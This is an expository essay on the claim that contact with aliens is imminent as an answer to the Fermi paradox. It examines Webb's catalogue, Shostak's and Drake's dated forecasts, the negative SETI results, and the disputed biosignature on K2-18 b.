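# "Discovery is imminent" as an answer to the Fermi paradox

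## What the claim says, and whether Webb's catalogue lists it

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the expectation that technological civilisations are common in our galaxy and the absence of any evidence of them. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked "Where is everybody?" over lunch at Los Alamos in the summer of 1950. Stephen Webb, a British physicist who has collected answers to the question since the 1980s, tells the story in *If the Universe Is Teeming with Aliens ... Where Is Everybody?* (2015). Fermi and three colleagues had talked about flying saucers on the way to lunch, and he asked the question suddenly, after the conversation had moved on. His companions understood at once that he meant visitors from other stars. One of them, Herbert York, recalled that Fermi made some quick estimates and concluded that such visitors should have reached Earth long ago,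 and many times over. The galaxy has perhaps 400 billion stars and is some 13 billion years old, and a civilisation able to travel between stars could fill it in a few million years.

The observed fact in the paradox is that nobody has confirmed a sign of another civilisation. The scientist David Brin called this the Great Silence. The missing evidence is of two kinds. Michael Hart, whose 1975 paper set off the modern debate, started from the absence of aliens on Earth now, which he called Fact A. Other writers start from the lack of signals. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019), a study of how civilisations might settle the galaxy, treats these as separate constraints and rates Fact A as harder to explain.

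SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, looks mostly for artificial radio or laser signals. It began in 1960 at Green Bank, West Virginia, when the radio astronomer Frank Drake pointed a telescope at two nearby stars. Researchers now use the wider term technosignature for any observable sign of technology beyond Earth, including artefacts as well as signals. A biosignature is an observable sign of any kind of life, such as a gas or mineral that living things produce. Microbes can leave a biosignature but not a technosignature, so "discovery" can mean two very different events. Webb (2024) makes the same distinction, saying that finding any life would be momentous for science, but that for many people finding intelligent life would have the most profound impact.

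To estimate how many civilisations there might be to hear from, Drake drew up an equation for a meeting at Green Bank in 1961:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

Here N is the number of civilisations in our galaxy that we could now hear. R is the number of stars that form each year, fp the fraction of stars with planets, and ne the number of planets suitable for life per star with planets. Then fl is the fraction of suitable planets on which life appears, fi the fraction of those on which it becomes intelligent, fc the fraction of intelligent species that develop a culture able to communicate between the stars, and L the number of years such a culture spends communicating. Webb tries R = 1, fp = 0.5, ne = 2, fl = 1, fi = 1, fc = 0.1 and L = 1,000,000, which multiply to 100,000 civilisations. The book gives a million, apparently a slip, but a factor of ten hardly matters when the inputs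 are so uncertain. Astronomers know R reasonably well, but Webb suggests they have no idea what L is.

### Two premises

One answer to Fermi's question is that searches for alien civilisations have barely begun and are about to succeed. This assumes that past searches were too small to find civilisations even if they were common, and that searches are growing fast enough to succeed within years or a few decades.

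There is a good case that past searches have been small. SETI researchers use the term "cosmic haystack" for every combination of direction, frequency, time, sensitivity and signal type that a complete search would cover. Centauri Dreams' *Into the Cosmic Haystack* (2018) explains that the needles are detectable signatures of technology, so a single species may account for many of them. In *How Much SETI Has Been Done?* (2018), the astronomer Jason Wright and colleagues built an eight-dimensional model of the haystack to calculate what fraction of it astronomers had examined. They concluded that astronomers had done very little searching in nearly sixty years compared with what it would take to rule out even a large number of "loud" beacons.

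In *The Fermi Paradox Is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (2016), Robert Gray estimated how much of one dimension, radio frequency, astronomers had searched. The atmosphere lets microwaves through from about 1 to 10 GHz. Surveys of much of the sky had covered 0.3 GHz of that, or about 3 per cent. Targeted searches had covered 2 GHz, but only for 800 stars. Most surveys also observe each position for only minutes, so they would probably miss a transmitter that is usually off. Gray took his figures from searches published in 2000 and 2004, so they understate what astronomers have covered since. His logical point, that an incomplete search is no evidence of complete absence, does not depend on those figures. People who expect an early discovery can easily forget that an incomplete search is no evidence of presence either.

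Searches have grown, but that does not mean a detection must come soon. Project META could study a million radio channels at once in 1985, and its 1995 successor was called the Billion-channel Extra-Terrestrial Array. The science writer Keith Cooper illustrates the remaining gap in Centauri Dreams' *Exploring the Contact Paradox* (2020). Suppose that 10,000 technological species share a galaxy of 100 to 200 billion stars. Astronomers would then have to search 10 to 20 million stars, on average, to find one of them. Before Breakthrough Listen, a $100 million programme funded by Yuri Milner, they had listened closely to about a thousand stars, for half an hour or so each. A sample of that size would contain, on average, at most one ten-thousandth of a civilisation, so the silence is unsurprising.

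Breakthrough Listen is to survey a million stars in detail, a thousandfold increase. If the galaxy has 10,000 civilisations, the expected number in the sample rises by the same factor, to between 0.05 and 0.1. The most likely result is still nothing, even before allowing for species that happen not to be transmitting during the half hour of observation. On that assumption, past searches were too small, but this much larger one will probably fail too. Optimism would be reasonable if the galaxy had a million civilisations, because the expected number in the sample would then be five to ten, but with only a hundred there would be almost no chance of success. The prospects therefore depend on how many civilisations the galaxy has, and we can infer almost nothing about that number from the small size of past searches.

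Because of the speed of light, one premise can also hold without the other. Physics World considers aliens who message us only after noticing us, and whose first messages take 500 years to arrive. Contact might then be a millennium or so away, and better receivers would not bring it forward.

A supporter of SETI can accept one premise and doubt the other. *Internalizing Null Extraterrestrial "Signals"* (2014), by a self-described staunch supporter of the search, reports the usual defence that astronomers have only briefly sampled the possible domains of space, time and wavelength. The writer nonetheless suspects that there are very few needles in the haystack at any one time. These views are consistent, and they imply that the search is worth making and may take a very long time.

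If past searches were too small to find anything, that alone explains why astronomers have heard nothing so far. Predicting that searches will succeed in the coming decades makes the answer more exciting and easier to refute, but it doesn't help explain the lack of signals up to now.

### The nearest entries in Webb's catalogue

Webb's book, the best-known catalogue of answers to the Fermi paradox, does not list "Discovery is imminent" among the 75 numbered solutions in its 2015 edition. In solutions 1 to 10, aliens are or were here; in 11 to 50, they exist but we have yet to see or hear from them; and in 51 to 74, they do not exist. Solution 75 is Webb's own view.

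The closest match is Solution 29, "We Haven't Listened Long Enough" (pp. 146–147), which Webb calls the position of most SETI enthusiasts. On this view, civilisations are out there, talking to each other and perhaps even to us, but we haven't searched for long enough to detect them. Webb explains that a radio telescope takes in only a small patch of sky, so there are millions of directions to point it and billions of frequencies to check in each. If the signal is a short burst, the telescope must also be observing when it arrives. Laser signals are even harder to detect, because the beams are so narrow that Earth would hardly ever lie in the path of one, and Webb says billions of civilisations could be conversing by laser without our noticing.

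That is more or less the whole premise about small searches. Parts of it also appear in neighbouring entries: Solutions 25, 26 and 27 explain the silence by our ignorance of how to listen, at which frequency, and where to look. The premise about rapid success is missing. Solution 29 gives no date and no estimate of how fast the search is progressing, and its practical advice is patience. Webb does open the entry with Drake's 1991 forecast of a detection before 2000, but only to ask whether Drake was being impatient. The forecast failed, but its failure did not refute Solution 29. If anything, Solution 29 counts against the premise about rapid success, because the more ways a signal can escape us, the better the solution explains the lack of detections so far and the less reason it gives to expect one soon.

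A later calculation is similar. *A Quantitative Assessment of Communicating Extra-Terrestrial Intelligent Civilizations in the Galaxy* (2020) deals with artificial signals that resemble fast radio bursts, the millisecond flashes of radio waves that reach us mostly from other galaxies. Fixing the type of signal in advance greatly narrows the search, but the constraints are still weak. If such signals are detectable only out to about 100 parsecs, or some 330 light years, then observing fewer than one in ten years is still consistent with up to about 80 being emitted a year. The paper concludes that "we simply have not observed long enough yet" and that there is essentially no paradox, but it gives no estimate of when we will have observed long enough.

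Solution 29 has a clear advantage over much of the catalogue because it assumes very little about how aliens behave. Wright complains in *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021) that many proposed solutions ascribe to all alien species behaviours that are not even universal among humans. Milan Ćirković, the astronomer who wrote *The Great Silence* (2018), calls such solutions "exclusive". Solution 29 is not exclusive in this sense, since it rests on the limits of our own telescopes. Webb still finds it unsatisfactory, because he thinks evidence should have been here long before anyone began to listen. Wright answers worries of this kind by arguing that we understand the detectability of alien technology too poorly to know whether the paradox needs a solution.

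Two other entries are easy to confuse with a forecast of discovery. In Solution 28, "The Signal is Already There in the Data", the difficulty is recognising a signal, whereas in Solution 29 it is collecting enough observations. Webb notes that between 1972 and 1976 Ben Zuckerman and Patrick Palmer examined more than 650 nearby Sun-like stars and recorded ten pulses that could conceivably have been artificial, and that META recorded several more between 1985 and 1994. None repeated when astronomers looked again, and radio interference from Earth is a good explanation for them. Astronomers may also have mistaken something artificial for something natural. For example, a star wrapped in dust gives off excess infrared light, and so would a star that a civilisation had enclosed in energy collectors.

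If Solution 28 is right, a discovery could come tomorrow from old data, or never, if nobody thinks of the right way to look. A recent version of the idea, in UCLA's *New SETI strategy suggests alien signals could be hiding in plain sight*, begins with Galileo, who recorded Neptune in December 1612 but took it for a star. The UCLA astronomer who proposed the strategy thinks that ordinary radio and optical surveys may already contain signals from nearby civilisations, if they want us to find them. PBS's *We've Been Looking for Aliens for 70 Years* presents that possibility alongside another, that the messages will be glaringly obvious in the giant surveys now starting. Only the second possibility depends on the search growing, and the programme presents it as a "maybe".

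Solution 14, "Wait a Moment", is about a different idea, although its title is the most promising. It describes a computer model by Bezsudnov and Snarski, who divided an imaginary galaxy into a square grid with 10,000 cells on each side and ran the model for 320,000 steps. Civilisations appear at random in empty cells. Each grows outward by one layer of cells per step until it reaches a fixed natural lifetime, then shrinks by one layer per step until it vanishes. When two civilisations meet, both receive extra time. If the extra time is zero, the occupied volume is proportional to the birth probability and to the cube of the natural lifetime, and meetings are very unlikely for the values tried. Above a certain threshold, civilisations join into a cluster that fills the galaxy.

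The modellers conclude that, if the real values lie in the right range, such an expansion is under way now and we have only to wait for aliens to spread as far as us. This doesn't depend on improvements in our searches. The "moment" may be very long, since Webb remarks elsewhere in the chapter that one step in such models can represent 12,000 years. He thinks the model is far too simple to show that a wave of colonists is heading towards us. That seems fair, partly because the model assumes that news of each meeting spreads instantly through civilisations that may be thousands of light years across.

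The first edition of Webb's catalogue, *Where Is Everybody?* (2002), had fifty solutions. David Brandt-Erichsen's review for the National Space Society mentions among them the possibility that we have not looked or listened long enough. Anthony Williams's review mentions signals that we have received but not properly analysed. Neither review gives a heading or a number, so the exact counterpart of Solution 29 in that edition is unconfirmed.

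### Other catalogues

The astrophysicist Duncan Forgan, in *Solving Fermi's Paradox*, sorts the solutions into three classes, which he calls Rare Earth, Catastrophist and Uncommunicative. No chapter or section heading in the book names the claim that discovery is imminent. The nearest is "The Future of Fact A", where "Fact A" is Forgan's term for the Great Silence as a whole. This section covers current and future searches by radio and optical telescopes and by less familiar means such as neutrinos and gravitational waves. It appears in the concluding chapter, among the prospects for research, not in the parts of the book that set out solutions.

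Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, comes closer to the forecast. He attempted a new classification of the solutions and then asked what each class implied for practical SETI. He concluded that the (neo)catastrophic class, which explains the silence by disasters that destroy life or set it back, gave on balance the strongest justification for "guarded optimism" about current and near-future searches. This optimism follows from accepting a solution in which the catastrophes, rather than the prospect of a detection, resolve the paradox.

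"Discovery is imminent" is thus better understood as a stance than as an established hypothesis. People who take this stance usually hold something like Solution 29 and also expect a discovery within the next few decades, a prediction that needs separate support. Webb has not taken this stance, and his 2024 paper is about what it would mean for humanity if the searches keep finding nothing.

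## The forecast of an alien signal or artefact

Frank Drake forecast a detection before 2000. Webb dates this forecast to 1991, but Drake had held the view for years. The Associated Press (1983) reported that he was confident of contact before the turn of the century because the equipment was improving so quickly. Engineers were about to make the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico 2,000 times as sensitive, and a Harvard project would soon monitor 128,000 channels at once, compared with one in the first search.

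Drake repeated the forecast in *Is Anyone Out There?*, the 1992 book he wrote with Dava Sobel. In *Nonfiction*, a Los Angeles Times review, Raksin (1992) quotes him as saying that he "fully expects" to witness the discovery "before the year 2000". According to the Kirkus Reviews review of the book, Drake saw an upcoming NASA project to monitor 28 million channels as the culmination of SETI. The project started in October 1992, and Congress cancelled it in 1993.

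Drake was therefore unlucky with his instrument, but he had also assumed a great deal about the aliens. Raksin points out that the forecast depends on 1 per cent of civilisations lasting a billion years, which alone makes the average lifetime at least ten million years. With the values Webb tried for the other factors in the Drake equation, N comes to a million, a hundred times the figure of 10,000 that later forecasts took from Drake. Scientific American reported in January 2011 that, despite the failure, Drake still thought success was only a matter of time.

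### Shostak's calculation

Seth Shostak, senior astronomer at the SETI Institute, has made the most explicit forecast. In *When Will We Find the Extraterrestrials?*, Shostak (2009) jokes that everybody in SETI has a date in mind that depends closely on how many years they have left until retirement. He wanted to give an answer that people might believe.

He starts with a guess at N, the number of civilisations now broadcasting. He then assumes that the search doubles in speed every 18 months, because SETI relies on digital electronics and so benefits from Moore's law, the growth in the computing power that a dollar buys. If astronomers observe the interesting star systems strictly in order of distance, he can calculate how far from Earth they will have searched by any given year. He forecasts a detection in the year when they will have listened to enough systems to find a broadcaster. Carl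 Sagan's guess of a couple of million civilisations gives 2015, Isaac Asimov's 670,000 gives 2023, and Drake's 10,000 gives 2027, after a search of the nearest million systems.

The last date follows from the doubling time. In 2009 astronomers had looked carefully at fewer than 1,000 stars, so they needed a thousandfold increase. Ten doublings give a 1,024-fold increase and take 15 years at 18 months each, which leads to 2024.

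The gaps between the dates are harder to understand, and they show that the dates are less precise than they look. The number of systems to search is inversely proportional to N, so going from Asimov's guess to Drake's multiplies it by 67. That is about six doublings, or nine years, but Shostak's dates are only four years apart. Going from Sagan's guess to Asimov's triples the number, which should take less than two and a half years, but Shostak allows eight. The shape of the galaxy can't account for this, since it affects how far away the nearest broadcaster is, not how many systems astronomers must search to reach it.

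The doubling time matters more. In 2010 Drake returned to Green Bank to repeat his 1960 search. He told Scientific American that the original had taken 200 hours and the repeat took 0.8 seconds. That is a 900,000-fold speed-up, or nearly 20 doublings in 50 years, about one every two and a half years. One experiment is a crude test, but at that pace a thousandfold increase takes 25 years. Space Daily's *First Contact Within 20 Years* (2004) reported an earlier, more cautious version of Shostak's forecast, in which the doubling time lengthened to 36 months after 2015. Starting from 1,000 stars in 2009, the search would then reach its millionth system in 2033.

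Even a completed search of a million systems might find nothing. Suppose that N broadcasters are scattered at random among S candidate systems and that astronomers search n of them. The expected number of broadcasters in the sample is nN/S, and the chance of finding at least one is

P = 1 − exp(−nN/S)

Nobody knows S, so the table uses two illustrative values: 10 billion, if only a small share of stars have suitable planets, and 200 billion, if every star in the galaxy counts. In both cases n is a million.

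| N | Chance of a detection if S = 10 billion | Chance of a detection if S = 200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000,000 (Sagan) | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 670,000 (Asimov) | almost 100% | 96% |
| 10,000 (Drake) | 63% | 5% |

For Drake's N, then, the forecast depends heavily on S, which isn't apparent from Shostak's dates. If S is 10 billion, a million systems contain one broadcaster on average, and a search of that many is somewhat more likely than not to succeed. If S is 200 billion, the same search would usually fail.

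### Transmitters that nobody could detect

The formula also assumes that astronomers will notice every broadcaster they point a telescope at. *When Will We Achieve Contact?*, a 2004 paper by H. Paul Shuch, focuses its criticism on this assumption. Shuch, then executive director of the SETI League, which is separate from the SETI Institute, accepted extrapolating human technology but objected that "the 'other end' of the communications link is completely out of our hands". He quoted Shostak's own list of omissions, which included the transmitters' power, their duty cycle (the share of the time they are switched on) and the possibility that our telescopes cover the wrong frequencies, and argued that a rational forecast has to consider these factors. He also suspected that the forecast was motivated by fundraising, because the SETI Institute was raising money for a new telescope and investors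 want to know when to expect a return.

Shostak admitted to many uncertainties, but told Space Daily that he had made the prediction "using the assumptions adopted by the SETI research community itself". This is a fair answer to the charge that he invented convenient numbers, but it doesn't address the omissions. Drake's N is supposed to count civilisations we could hear, but none of the seven factors in his equation measures the power or frequency of a transmitter. If a search would catch only one broadcaster in a hundred, the 63 per cent in the table falls to 1 per cent.

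Shuch, in *When Will We Reach India?*, was kinder two years later. He called the methodology sound, whatever one thought of the assumptions, and compared Shostak to Columbus promising Queen Isabella that he would reach India in sixty days if his assumptions were correct. He also admitted that he had wrongly forecast 5,000 amateur SETI stations by 2000, when there were just over a hundred. The two editorials are compatible. Shostak calculated when a detection would come if aliens were numerous and sent strong signals on the frequencies we search, and Shuch objected that we have no idea whether those conditions hold.

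### The date moves

Shostak first gave his dates at a congress in Bremen in October 2003. *Alien life is not so far away* (Shostak, 2003) put the first detection between 2014 and 2027 and the nearest alien society between 200 and 1,000 light years away. Shostak also bet everybody in the audience a cup of coffee that a detection would come within two dozen years. In 2004 he predicted one within two decades. He repeated the two-dozen-year bet to a new audience in 2009, which moved the deadline to 2033, and in a TED talk in 2012, which moved it to 2036. In Nautilus' *If ET Exists, We'll Find Him in the Next 20 Years* (2016), he wrote that he had bet a coffee on 2035.

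The 2003, 2009 and 2012 versions all look exactly 24 years ahead. Shostak has openly acknowledged the earlier deadline, reminding an audience of science journalists about the Bremen bet in October 2017. Scientific American's *Intelligent Aliens May Know about Us* calculated that he had ten years left before he would owe the coffee he had wagered. The latest easily found statement is from June 2021, when RNZ's *Scientists sense they are getting closer to discovering aliens* reported that he remained convinced. By December 2026 the dates for Sagan's and Asimov's guesses have passed, and the Bremen bet has less than a year left.

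In 2009 Shostak said that if a generation passed without a detection, there would be "something very fundamentally wrong with our assumptions". The column *When Does SETI Throw in the Towel?* is less willing to draw a conclusion. If SETI has found nothing by the second half of the century, its writer would change the search strategy before deciding that there is nobody to find. Shostak's version is better science, because a generation without a detection would count against his assumptions.

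### What happened to the telescope

The forecast relied on the Allen Telescope Array in northern California, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen helped to pay for. In 2009 it had 42 dishes, each six metres across, and Shostak expected it to grow to 350, "funding permitted". It still has 42. *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point* (Sheikh, Hort and colleagues, 2026), which Shostak co-authored, reports that 28 of them now have new receivers.

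Computing hasn't removed every bottleneck either. In 2016 the array could check three stars at once, and Shostak thought that more computer power could raise this to over 100. Sheikh and colleagues can record only two beams at a time at the fine frequency resolution their survey needs, and they use one as a control to filter out interference from Earth. A full year of the survey would produce about 3.7 petabytes, roughly the capacity of the observatory's server, so they plan to delete the raw data from any night without an interesting signal. They also have to arrange for passing Starlink satellites to redirect or switch off their phone signals, because a single pass can otherwise blind the array for 15 seconds. Three pilot nights in 2023 produced no detection.

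Moore's law also does little to increase the collecting area of radio telescopes. In the 2017 talk that Scientific American covered, Shostak estimated that this area grows about a hundredfold per century, or doubles about every 15 years. Faster electronics let astronomers examine more stars and more channels, but detecting fainter transmitters mostly takes bigger dishes or longer observations. He estimated that our equipment still needed to be about 10,000 times more sensitive to detect radars like ours from planets a few tens of light years away.

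### Millions of stars, and nothing heard

Other telescopes made up for much of the shortfall. Breakthrough Listen rented time at Green Bank and at Parkes in Australia. Its results so far are all negative. In October 2026, BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *I'm very optimistic there's life out there* reported still no sign of life of any kind beyond Earth.

How much we can learn from these negative results depends on the power of the transmitters. Astronomers measure this as equivalent isotropic radiated power, the power a transmitter would need to look equally bright if it broadcast in all directions. A big dish concentrates its beam, so Arecibo's million-watt radar looked as bright as a transmitter of about 10¹³ watts to anyone in its path. One Breakthrough Listen survey could have detected about that much power from its 1,327 targets, according to Croft (2026), in *A Wideband Technosignature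 Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars*. But those targets came from a sample that extends to about 50 parsecs, or 160 light years, and on Shostak's own figures the nearest society is farther away than that.

The same observations also covered many other stars that lay behind or near the targets. *Simulating the Stellar Bycatch* (Mason, Garrett and Siemion, 2025) used a model of the Milky Way to estimate how many. Earlier researchers had found 288,315 stars in the survey's beams using the catalogue from Gaia, a European satellite that maps the galaxy. Gaia misses faint and distant stars, and the simulation of 1,229 telescope pointings contained 6,182,364 stellar objects. By simple count, astronomers had observed more than Shostak's million stars several years before his date for Drake's N, without finding anything.

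If a search of n stars finds nothing, then with 95 per cent confidence fewer than 3/n of such stars have a detectable transmitter. (When the expected number of detections is three, the chance of seeing none is exp(−3), or 5 per cent.) Suppose first, as Shostak did, that every transmitter is detectable. With 6.18 million stars searched and 200 billion in the galaxy, N can be at most about 97,000. This limit excludes Sagan's and Asimov's guesses. Drake's guess of 10,000 is consistent with finding nothing, because the expected number of detections is 0.3 and the chance of seeing none is 73 per cent. Reducing S to 10 billion candidates does not change this limit, as long as candidates are equally common in the beams and in the rest of the galaxy, because the number of candidates searched shrinks in the same proportion.

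The assumption is far too generous, because most of those six million stars are thousands of light years away. The table shows the results of applying the same rule to Mason and colleagues' star counts for Green Bank at each level of power, again with an illustrative 200 billion stars.

| Power of each transmitter (watts) | Simulated stars within range | Largest N consistent with no detection |
|---|---|---|
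| 10¹⁴ | 1,828 | 330 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 36,071 | 17 million |
| 10¹⁶ | 367,616 | 1.6 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 3,091,788 | 190,000 |
| 10¹⁸ | 5,115,832 | 120,000 |

If alien transmitters are ten or even a hundred times as powerful as Arecibo's was, all three guesses are well within the limits. Sagan's couple of million becomes too high at around 10¹⁶ watts, and Asimov's 670,000 becomes too high somewhere between that and 10¹⁷ watts. Mason and colleagues equate 10¹⁷ watts with a civilisation that controls the energy resources of a whole planet. Drake's 10,000 is within the limits at every power level. The model undercounts stars close to the Sun, so the first row is a little too permissive, but this hardly affects the comparison. Mason and colleagues' own headline limit is that at most about one system in 100,000 within 2,500 parsecs has a transmitter above 5 × 10¹⁶ watts.

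These limits apply to transmitters that are on nearly all the time and send a narrow tone, between 1.1 and 3.45 GHz, whose frequency drifts very little. Human transmitters increasingly spread their power over a wide band, and the standard software would miss such a signal. Croft therefore looked for wideband emission from 210,191 stars within 100 parsecs, using images that the Very Large Array in New Mexico made between 2017 and 2026. A first match produced 51 convincing associations between a star and a radio source. Fifty of the stars are known natural emitters, and the remaining source is probably a background object that appears close to the star in the sky. Later measurements of each star's position found no more unexplained sources than chance would produce.

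The survey's breadth reduces its sensitivity. Croft's limit for a typical star is 8 × 10¹⁷ watts, about a million times the Earth's present radio leakage in comparable units. Red dwarfs make up most of the sample, and their natural flares can look just like transmitters. He could use nearly all the stars only for transmitters above roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ watts, and he concludes that fewer than 2.3 in 100,000 stars have a steady transmitter that powerful. Among 200 billion stars, that limit still allows more than four million such transmitters. The limits are weaker for transmitters that switch on and off. Counting any star detected at least once, Croft can rule out always-on transmitters around more than 3.8 in 100,000 stars, but the limit rises to 12 in 100,000 for transmitters that are on a tenth of the time.

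Power, duty cycle and frequency have all turned out to matter, as Shuch said they would. *Are aliens running out of places to hide?* (Cooper, 2026) quotes a researcher who describes the millimetre and submillimetre bands as almost completely unexplored for SETI. The searches have made very numerous and very loud civilisations unlikely, but they have hardly tested Drake's guess of 10,000 civilisations, on which Shostak based his latest date. They therefore give no particular reason to expect a signal by 2027 or 2036.

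### A bet on artefacts

A signal is detectable only while it is passing Earth, but an artefact can remain detectable for much longer. Shostak noted this advantage in 2016, but added that anything outside the solar system would have to be huge for us to see it. Avi Loeb, a Harvard astronomer who directs the Galileo Project, is looking for artefacts that have come closer to Earth.

Loeb has accepted a $1,000 bet from Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic, that nobody will make a confirmed discovery of alien visitation or technology by 31 December 2030. Loeb wins if at least two of NASA, the National Science Foundation and the American Astronomical Society affirm such a discovery by that date. The discovery can involve UFOs, interstellar objects that turn out to be alien technology, or an alien life form on Earth. The money goes to the Galileo Project's foundation whoever wins.

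Loeb argues that the search for artefacts began in earnest only in 2025, with the launch of the Rubin Observatory, the construction of three Galileo Project observatories and the discovery of the interstellar object 3I/ATLAS, which he considers anomalous. The galaxy has billions of Sun-like stars with Earth-like planets, most of them billions of years older than the solar system. He says that even a probe as slow as Voyager could cross the galactic disc in less than a billion years. (At Voyager's 17 kilometres a second, crossing the full 100,000 light years would take closer to two billion, but many of those planets have had that long.) He also defends optimism, arguing that hopes sometimes help to fulfil themselves. Shermer replies that he has been documenting predictions of imminent disclosure since 1992 and is still waiting for proof.

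Loeb gives good reasons to look, but they don't yield a date, because he doesn't estimate how many artefacts pass through the solar system or how many of them the new observatories would recognise. Shostak at least supplied numbers that others could check. The terms also mean that the forecast could fail even if evidence of aliens were found. A radio message from another star wouldn't count, and if an artefact turned up late in 2030, two cautious institutions might not agree in time on what it was.

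## The forecast of simple life, and what finding it would show

A search for simple life can succeed even if nobody has built a transmitter. Microbes released gases into Earth's atmosphere for billions of years before animals appeared, and a distant astronomer with a good enough telescope could have detected those gases for much of that time.

The main method today works only for planets that pass in front of their star as seen from Earth. During a transit, the planet blocks a little of the starlight, and a much smaller amount filters through the rim of its atmosphere. Each gas absorbs particular wavelengths, so the planet blocks slightly more light at those wavelengths. Astronomers plot the blocked light against wavelength and test which mixtures of gases would produce the pattern. The planet K2-18 b blocks about 0.28 per cent of its star's light, and the features in its spectrum change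 that figure by only 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points.

The method works best for planets of small stars and for light, hydrogen-rich atmospheres, which extend farther into space. Habitable planets of Sun-like stars are still beyond the reach of the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST), as Madhusudhan, Constantinou and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *New Constraints on DMS and DMDS in the Atmosphere of K2-18 b*.

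One gas is rarely proof of life. Methane can come from microbes or from ordinary chemistry, so astronomers prefer combinations such as methane and oxygen, which react with each other and disappear unless something keeps replacing them. Different molecules can also absorb light at nearly the same wavelengths, and a faint dip in the light may come from the instrument. On Mars, a rover can examine rock for organic carbon and for minerals that microbes leave behind when they draw energy from chemical reactions. But non-living chemistry can make many of the same minerals.

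### The dated forecasts

Ellen Stofan, then NASA's chief scientist, made the best-known forecast at a panel in Washington on 7 April 2015. Eos' *NASA Hopes to Find Strong Indications of Life Beyond Earth Soon* quotes her as expecting strong indications of life within a decade and definitive evidence "within 10 to 20 to 30 years". Other accounts narrowed the range for definitive evidence. Netburn (2015), in *NASA*, gave 10 to 20 years, while WGBH's *Definite evidence of alien life within 20-30 years* (2015) and a background paper by the House Science Committee (2015) gave 20 to 30. Stofan said she meant microbes, not "little green men".

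Her deadline for strong indications was April 2025. The main claim about K2-18 b came out that month, and NASA announced its most promising Martian rock in September. Neither is probably a strong indication, because independent astronomers disputed the K2-18 b claim and nobody has ruled out a non-living origin for the rock's features. Her deadline for definitive evidence is 2045 on the widest reading of her forecast.

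Stofan based her forecast on scientists knowing where and how to look and, in most cases, having the technology. This suggests that a search would find life if it is there, but doesn't show that it is there. Air & Space Magazine's *How Long Before We Find Extraterrestrial Life?* objected that a habitable world need not be inhabited. Shostak's radio forecast has a similar gap.

Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal until 2025, is more careful. In November 2026, Fox's *Martin Rees* reported his view that evidence may come within 10 or 20 years "if simple life is widespread". Because his forecast is conditional, Rees would not be wrong if astronomers searched well and found nothing by 2046. That result would suggest that simple life isn't widespread. He is less hopeful about intelligence, which may have depended on a series of unlikely evolutionary events and may not last long where it does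 arise. An earlier profile, Michigan Tech's *Martin J. Rees*, reports that he thought detecting technosignatures was unlikely, even though he chaired Breakthrough Listen's advisory group. The space scientist Maggie Aderin-Pocock expects a positive detection by 2075, according to McDonald's *'There is life out there!' Leading scientist insists aliens WILL be found* (2025).

Many more scientists believe in alien life than have forecast its discovery. Hughes (2026), in *Most experts now believe aliens exist. Here’s what convinced them*, cites a survey in which 86.6 per cent of astrobiologists agreed that extraterrestrial life likely exists somewhere in the universe, and 58.2 per cent agreed that complex or intelligent life does. If life arose only once in each galaxy, the 86.6 per cent would be right, because there would be hundreds of billions of inhabited planets, but every search for life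 elsewhere in our own galaxy would fail.

### The gas on K2-18 b

K2-18 b is 124 light years away and orbits a red dwarf every 33 days. It has about 2.6 times Earth's radius and 8.6 times its mass. Nikku Madhusudhan's group in Cambridge thinks it may be a "hycean" world, with an ocean under a thin hydrogen atmosphere. In 2023 the group reported methane, carbon dioxide and a weak hint of dimethyl sulphide (DMS), a gas that on Earth comes mainly from marine plankton.

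Madhusudhan and colleagues then observed one transit in mid-infrared light, over nearly six hours in April 2024. They concluded that the spectrum contained DMS, the related gas dimethyl disulphide (DMDS), or both, at a significance of about 3 sigma. If they modelled the noise correctly, noise alone would produce a result that strong about three times in a thousand. They estimated the abundance of at least one of the gases at more than 10 parts per million, over 10,000 times the level on Earth.

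The 3 sigma figure comes from comparing two models. The spectrum was about 20 times as probable under a model with the two gases as under the same model without them. This ratio gives little information about a third model that includes a gas missing from both.

Luque, Piaulet-Ghorayeb and colleagues (2025), in *Insufficient evidence for DMS and DMDS in the atmosphere of K2-18 b*, tried such a model on the new observation combined with the earlier near-infrared ones. With the Cambridge group's version of the spectrum, adding DMS and DMDS made the model slightly less probable. With the Luque team's own versions, it made the model 10 to 16 times as probable, well short of the factor of about 150 they require for a detection. Ethane fitted just as well. A DMS molecule is two methyl groups joined by a sulphur atom, and ethane is the same two groups joined directly, so both absorb strongly at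 3.4 and 6.9 micrometres. Ethane also forms readily when light breaks up methane, which K2-18 b certainly has.

They also found the mid-infrared features implausibly large. The atmosphere would have to be about 422 kelvin to produce them, but the hottest point on a perfectly dark, airless planet in the same orbit would reach only 380 kelvin. The 422-kelvin estimate is uncertain by more than 130 degrees, so this comparison alone doesn't refute the claim. But the more precise near-infrared data also indicate a much cooler atmosphere.

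A more basic objection is that there may be no signal. *K2-18b Does Not Meet The Standards of Evidence For Life* (2025) attributes the features to red noise, meaning slow drifts in the instrument that do not average out the way random noise does. When the wavelengths were grouped as the paper prefers, 87.5 per cent of the model fits did not favour DMS or DMDS. Madhusudhan and colleagues had noticed drifts lasting minutes and allowed for them, which increased the uncertainty by about 30 per cent at the shortest wavelengths. The two teams disagree about whether that was enough.

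The Cambridge group replied in September 2026 with *A Homogeneous Survey of JWST MIRI Transmission Spectra of 10 Exoplanets* (Binet, Madhusudhan and colleagues, 2026), which analysed the mid-infrared spectra of ten planets in the same way and searched each for more than 150 substances. The group reasoned that a faulty instrument should leave the same pattern in every spectrum, whereas random noise should leave patterns that don't match. But the spectra of K2-18 b and two other temperate planets of similar type, TOI-732 c and TOI-270 d, resembled each other and differed from those of the seven planets that were too hot or too large for life.

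This is a good reason to think that the absorption is real, but it does less to support the case for life. Binet and colleagues still rate the evidence for complex molecules as low, and between two and ten molecules could explain each of the three spectra. For K2-18 b, DMS passes their threshold in all five published versions of the spectrum, but so do diethyl sulphide and chloroethane. For TOI-270 d, DMS hardly improves the fit, and the best candidate is benzonitrile. If three similar planets show similar absorption but only one spectrum clearly favours DMS, some carbon chemistry common to such atmospheres seems at least as likely an explanation as life.

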